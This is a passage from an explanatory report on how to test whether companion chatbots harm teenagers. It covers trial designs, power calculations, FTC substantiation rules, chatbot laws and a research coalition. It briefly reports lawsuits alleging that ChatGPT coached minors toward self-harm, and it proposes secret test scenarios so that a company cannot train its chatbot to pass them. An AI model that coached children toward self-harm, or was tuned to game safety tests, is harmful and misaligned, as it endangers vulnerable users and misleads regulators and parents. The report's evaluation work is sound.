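The trial would include about 6,170 teenagers, which is feasible because the VESTRI asthma trial enrolled about the same number of children. If researchers decided in advance to analyse the most distressed fifth separately, they would have about an 83 percent chance of ruling out a harm of 0.2 in that group, assuming the chatbot did not harm them. They would also have about a 70 percent chance of detecting a doubling of suicide attempts among users.

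The test would be fairly strict, because a chatbot that did half the tolerated harm, 0.05, would be more likely to fail than pass on each outcome. A company confident in its product could enlarge the trial to reduce the risk of failing by chance.

In a cohort study, researchers would follow 20,000 teenagers for five years, ideally recruiting them before they first used a companion chatbot, and question them twice a year. If half became regular users and researchers lost 30 percent of the follow-up time, each group would contribute about 35,000 person-years. Detecting a doubling of an outcome takes about 23.5 ÷ r person-years per group, where r is the outcome's usual yearly rate. The study could therefore detect a doubling of any outcome that affects at least 67 in 100,000 people a year, but not of suicide, which is rarer.

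The cohort would mainly look for slow changes, such as whether heavy users have fewer friends at 18.

An independent body would track outcomes in a known population of users by matching the company's usage records to hospital admissions and deaths, then publishing totals for users and similar non-users. This would be harder in the United States than in Denmark because the United States has no single national register of hospital care.

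The next table shows how large an increase the package would probably detect. The suicide figures use the rate for ages 15 to 19, and the psychosis figures use an assumed rate. "User-years" are years of use added up across users, with an equal number of years for non-users.

| Outcome | Usual rate a year | Source of evidence | Increase detectable with 80 percent power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide attempt | 2.7% | Cohort, 35,000 person-years per group | 13% |
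| First episode of psychosis | 30 per 100,000 | Surveillance, 1 million user-years | 24% |
| Suicide | 9.4 per 100,000 | Surveillance, 1 million user-years | 45% |
| Suicide among the heaviest 2 percent of users | 9.4 per 100,000 | Surveillance, 20,000 user-years | Nearly seven times the usual rate |

The whole package could not rule out a 20 percent rise in suicides, or about 19 extra deaths for every million teenagers using the chatbot for a year, and would have only about a one-in-four chance of detecting such a rise. It also could not rule out a fivefold risk among the few teenagers who spend whole evenings with the chatbot. The first two rows are optimistic, because unmeasured differences between users and non-users could easily produce a gap of 13 or 24 percent. The package would also miss any harm that takes more than five years to appear.

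A university team would hold the trial data and could publish without the company's consent, as the academics in the Facebook and Instagram experiments could. The company would list every safety study it starts, so readers would know if unfavourable ones went unpublished. Testers would keep some scenarios secret so the company could not train its chatbot on them.

The company would repeat the tests before releasing a new underlying model, longer memory, a new voice or a romantic character. It would also repeat them if teenagers' average use rose by more than, say, a fifth, because the trial's result applies only to the use observed in it.

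The company would then give each new version to a random half of users for two months. If 20,000 teenagers on each version answered and their answers showed no difference, the upper limit on added harm would be about 0.016. The company could add this to the limit from a six-month trial, which would be 0.056 among users if that trial also found no difference. Two new versions would bring the sum to about 0.09, and a third would take it past 0.1, requiring a new trial. Adding the limits overstates the likely harm, but it stops small changes from accumulating unnoticed. With answers from 200,000 teenagers per version, the company could release far more versions between trials.

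At launch, the company could say only that a named version had passed named tests. About a year later, it could claim "no average harm above 0.1." A claim about hospital admissions would take longer, because the matching could start only once enough teenagers had used the product.

### What the law asks of a safety claim

In the United States, a company that advertises a health-related product needs evidence for its safety claims before it runs the advertisement. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff explain in *Health Products Compliance Guidance* that these claims generally require "competent and reliable scientific evidence". According to the law firm Covington (2023), this means that experts must conduct and evaluate the research objectively, using methods their profession accepts, and that there must be enough research to support the claim in light of all the other evidence.

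The guidance applies to implied claims as well as explicit ones. If an advertisement has more than one reasonable interpretation, the company must be able to support each of them. A parent could reasonably take "safe for teens" to mean both that the chatbot blocks sexual content and that it won't make a child depressed. Small print may not help, because a disclosure fails if a significant minority of consumers still come away with a misleading impression. Press releases count as advertising, so the standard could apply to announcements like Alongside's.

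It is unclear how strictly the FTC's guidance would apply to a general-purpose chatbot. The guidance covers health-related apps, but a company could argue that a homework helper isn't one. It also only interprets the law and has no legal force of its own. According to McDermott's *FTC Issues New Health Products Compliance Guidance*, the evidence required depends partly on how feasible it is to obtain and on the consequences if the claim is false. A company might say that five-year data are not feasible for a product it replaces every year. That would be a good reason not to require such data for a claim about safety over six months, but it wouldn't justify letting the company imply lasting safety.

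The FTC's staff expect randomised trials for claims of health benefits. The law firm Kelley Drye objects in *Misguided* that the agency used to apply a more flexible standard and now demands more than the law requires. For chatbots, flexibility makes sense in one respect, because a trial gives the best evidence on average loneliness but linked health records give far better evidence on suicide.

The nearest precedent is the FTC's case against NGL, an anonymous messaging app. The company had marketed it as a "safe space for teens" and said that AI filtered out cyberbullying. The FTC and the Los Angeles District Attorney alleged that the filtering claims were false and that executives knew the dangers of such apps. In 2024 NGL agreed to pay $5 million and to stop offering the app to anyone under 18. Because the parties settled, no court decided how much evidence a company needs to call an app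 "safe". Users had complained of rampant bullying, which contradicted NGL's claim. The case would be harder against a company that had run one small trial with a null finding.

The FTC has also acted against claims that merely lacked support. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) notes that the agency ordered Workado to stop making unsubstantiated claims after the company exaggerated the accuracy of its tool for detecting AI-written text. The same reasoning could apply to a chatbot company that can't produce the tests behind its safety claim.

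In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven chatbot companies to provide information about safety, but it did not require any particular test. In October 2026, it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, but CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* links the subpoenas to safety incidents, not to claims about children.

JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study for Virginia's legislature, counted 16 states that had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026. Ten of the bills had specific provisions for minors. In September, California's governor signed another, SB 1119. It imposes time limits for minors, requires companies to have safety plans and makes them alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (2026). Companies that fail to act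 may be liable.

California's SB 243, as signed in 2025, requires companion chatbot companies to report each year, from July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services. That count is of little use without the number of users and the number of crises the chatbot missed. California could easily fix this by asking for those numbers in the same report.

These provisions require safeguards, but none requires a company to run a trial showing that teenagers are no worse off. Lawsuits may produce more evidence by bringing internal studies to light, as the school districts' case did with Meta's Project Mercury. Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Child Safety Sparks Laws and Lawsuits*, reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had coached minors towards self-harm, and that Texas filed its own suit nine days later.

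The European Union's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI, and it bans systems that exploit a person's age to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. Italy used data protection law to fine the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot, €5 million, partly over inadequate age checks (Mills, 2026, *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*). Britain's Online Safety Act, passed in 2023, requires the services it covers to assess their risks to children if children are likely to use them. Parliament wrote it mainly for search engines and platforms where users share content, so it is awkward to apply to private conversations with a chatbot. A risk assessment can also describe carefully what might go wrong without measuring how often it does.

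### Who should have to prove what?

Many critics of the industry think companies should have to prove a chatbot is safe before minors can use it. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors at all, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. The case for putting the burden on companies is strong because they hold the usage data, earn the revenue and decide when the product changes, while a parent can't run a trial. The American Psychological Association (2025) found "little to no evidence-base, expert input, or post-market monitoring" behind products such as Character.AI and ChatGPT. JCOTS concluded that companies had not shown enough commitment to confirming safety voluntarily.

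It is hard to decide what should count as proof that a chatbot is safe for children. If companies had to rule out a rise in suicides before launch, none could ever launch, because that evidence can come only from a product that already has a very large number of users. If they had to complete a five-year cohort study, every product would be obsolete before it was approved. A workable standard would require the tests before launch and the trial before wide release, and would accept that some questions remain open.

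Opponents add that waiting also harms people. Most of the young people in RAND's survey who ask chatbots for mental health advice had told nobody, and some of them may have no one else they would ask. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made a similar argument against a California law on social media, warning that it would cut young people off from "essential information and experiences". That objection applies equally to a ban on chatbots for minors. Teenagers might also lie about their age and use the adult version, which has fewer protections.

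A law requiring approval before release may also face a constitutional obstacle in the United States. Keith Fentonmiller argues in Techdirt that chatbots are legally indistinguishable from video games, which the Supreme Court gives full free-speech protection. If courts agree, such a law could be difficult to defend. A rule against unsupported advertising would be easier to defend, because it restricts the company's claims about the chatbot and not the chatbot's replies.

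The argument about lost benefits would be stronger if the benefits were better established. Most of the evidence comes from short trials, many of them of chatbots designed for therapy. A company that believes its companion chatbot helps lonely teenagers could test that belief in the same trial that tests for harm.

Others think the alarm is greater than the evidence supports. Dalia Hashad, a campaigner at the Future of Life Institute, says "we are in a public health emergency", which is more than anyone has shown. JCOTS recommends legislation but acknowledges that there is little evidence that chatbot design features cause harm across the population. The most precise trial in adults found almost no difference in emotional health between warm and cold chatbots. The dispute over social media also shows the danger of reading too much into correlations.

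Null findings are a good reason to doubt confident claims of harm, but they don't justify confidence that a chatbot is safe for children. The trials have mostly excluded minors and heavy users, and people outside the companies lack much of the data they would need to judge safety. If companies could use the missing evidence to justify inaction, they would have less reason to collect it.

The remaining position is that staged access with monitoring is enough. OpenAI takes a view close to this, praising SB 1119 because it "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools". Staged access is the most practical of these proposals, and the evidence package depends on it. But it works only if the early stages have a comparison group and the company has agreed in advance what result would stop the next stage; otherwise, it only slows the launch.

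### Weighing false reassurance against needless restriction

A rough calculation illustrates the trade-off between immediate and staged release for a new chatbot that a million teenagers want. If the chatbot is harmful, it would raise depression scores by d = 0.1 and put about 11,000 more of them above the clinical cut-off. If it is beneficial, it would bring 3,000 below the cut-off, a figure invented for this example because nobody has a good estimate. Giving it to only 50,000 teenagers in the first year would avoid 95 percent of the harm (10,450 cases) if it is harmful, but delay 95 percent of the benefit (2,850 cases) if it is beneficial.

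Starting small is the better choice if the chance that the chatbot is harmful is greater than

2,850 ÷ (2,850 + 10,450) = 21 percent

If the benefit were as large as the harm, the threshold would rise to 50 percent. So people can agree about the risk of harm and still disagree about restriction because they expect different benefits. The calculation counts one teenager made worse as equal to one made better, and it leaves out deaths. Someone who gives extra weight to severe, irreversible harm would start with a small release at a much lower probability of harm. The 50,000 early users would be more than enough for the trial, which would produce the evidence needed to end the delay.

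False reassurance can do harm that the calculation misses. A parent who believes a chatbot is safe may stop asking about it, and a school may recommend it to the pupils who are struggling most, so the claim itself can increase both exposure and risk. Needless restriction can also prolong itself, because a product that teenagers can't use produces no evidence that might show it is safe.

For a homework helper with modest use and obvious benefits, I would expect the tests and ordinary monitoring to be enough.

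A companion that remembers a child's secrets and plays a romantic partner has less certain benefits and more serious possible harms, so the company should have to complete the trial before offering it widely to minors.

### The research coalition's agenda

No single company or university could run all of these studies, and psychologists have begun to organise a shared effort. Fairplay (2026), a group that campaigns to protect children from technology companies, announced in February that it was helping to launch what is now the AI Psychological Research Coalition. Zak Stein founded the coalition with support from the psychologist Mitch Prinstein, the University of North Carolina, the Center for Humane Technology and the Human Change Foundation.

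The coalition held its first conference on 19 and 20 October 2026 in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026) reports that participants agreed on seven areas in urgent need of research:

- mental illness, including crises and deaths
- cognitive functioning, including learning
- social functioning, including attachment and relationships
- processes within the person, such as emotion regulation and identity
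- overreliance and dependency
- epistemology and information, or how people come to know and believe things
- human development, especially in children and adolescents

They also agreed to build shared research infrastructure, coordinate funding and keep a literature review up to date. Policy, legal and public health organisations promised to work with academic psychologists on frameworks for safety testing.

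The list of seven areas covers most of the outcomes in the package, and its attention to development could encourage the long studies that companies have little reason to fund. Shared infrastructure would help most with the cohort, because most research teams couldn't recruit 20,000 teenagers alone. But the list only names topics, without specifying a margin, a level of use or a period to test. If the coalition agreed on one loneliness questionnaire for teenagers and the smallest change worth preventing, researchers could compare trials of different products, and no company could choose a lenient margin for itself.

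The coalition's ties to campaigners deserve the same scrutiny as a company's funding of its own trials. Its literature review describes the project as "a joint effort to bridge research and advocacy", and several of its backers lobby for restrictions on chatbots. Advocates can ask good questions that companies avoid, but they may be slower to publicise a null finding. Registering studies in advance and publishing every result would protect both the coalition's work and a company's from that suspicion.

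Prinstein's survey is one reason to start soon. Among more than 2,000 middle school pupils in one state, over half already used chatbots, and two to four in a typical classroom said they would rather interact with an AI than with another child. It can't show whether chatbots caused that preference. Researchers could find out more by asking younger pupils the same question now, then repeating it after some of them have started using a chatbot.
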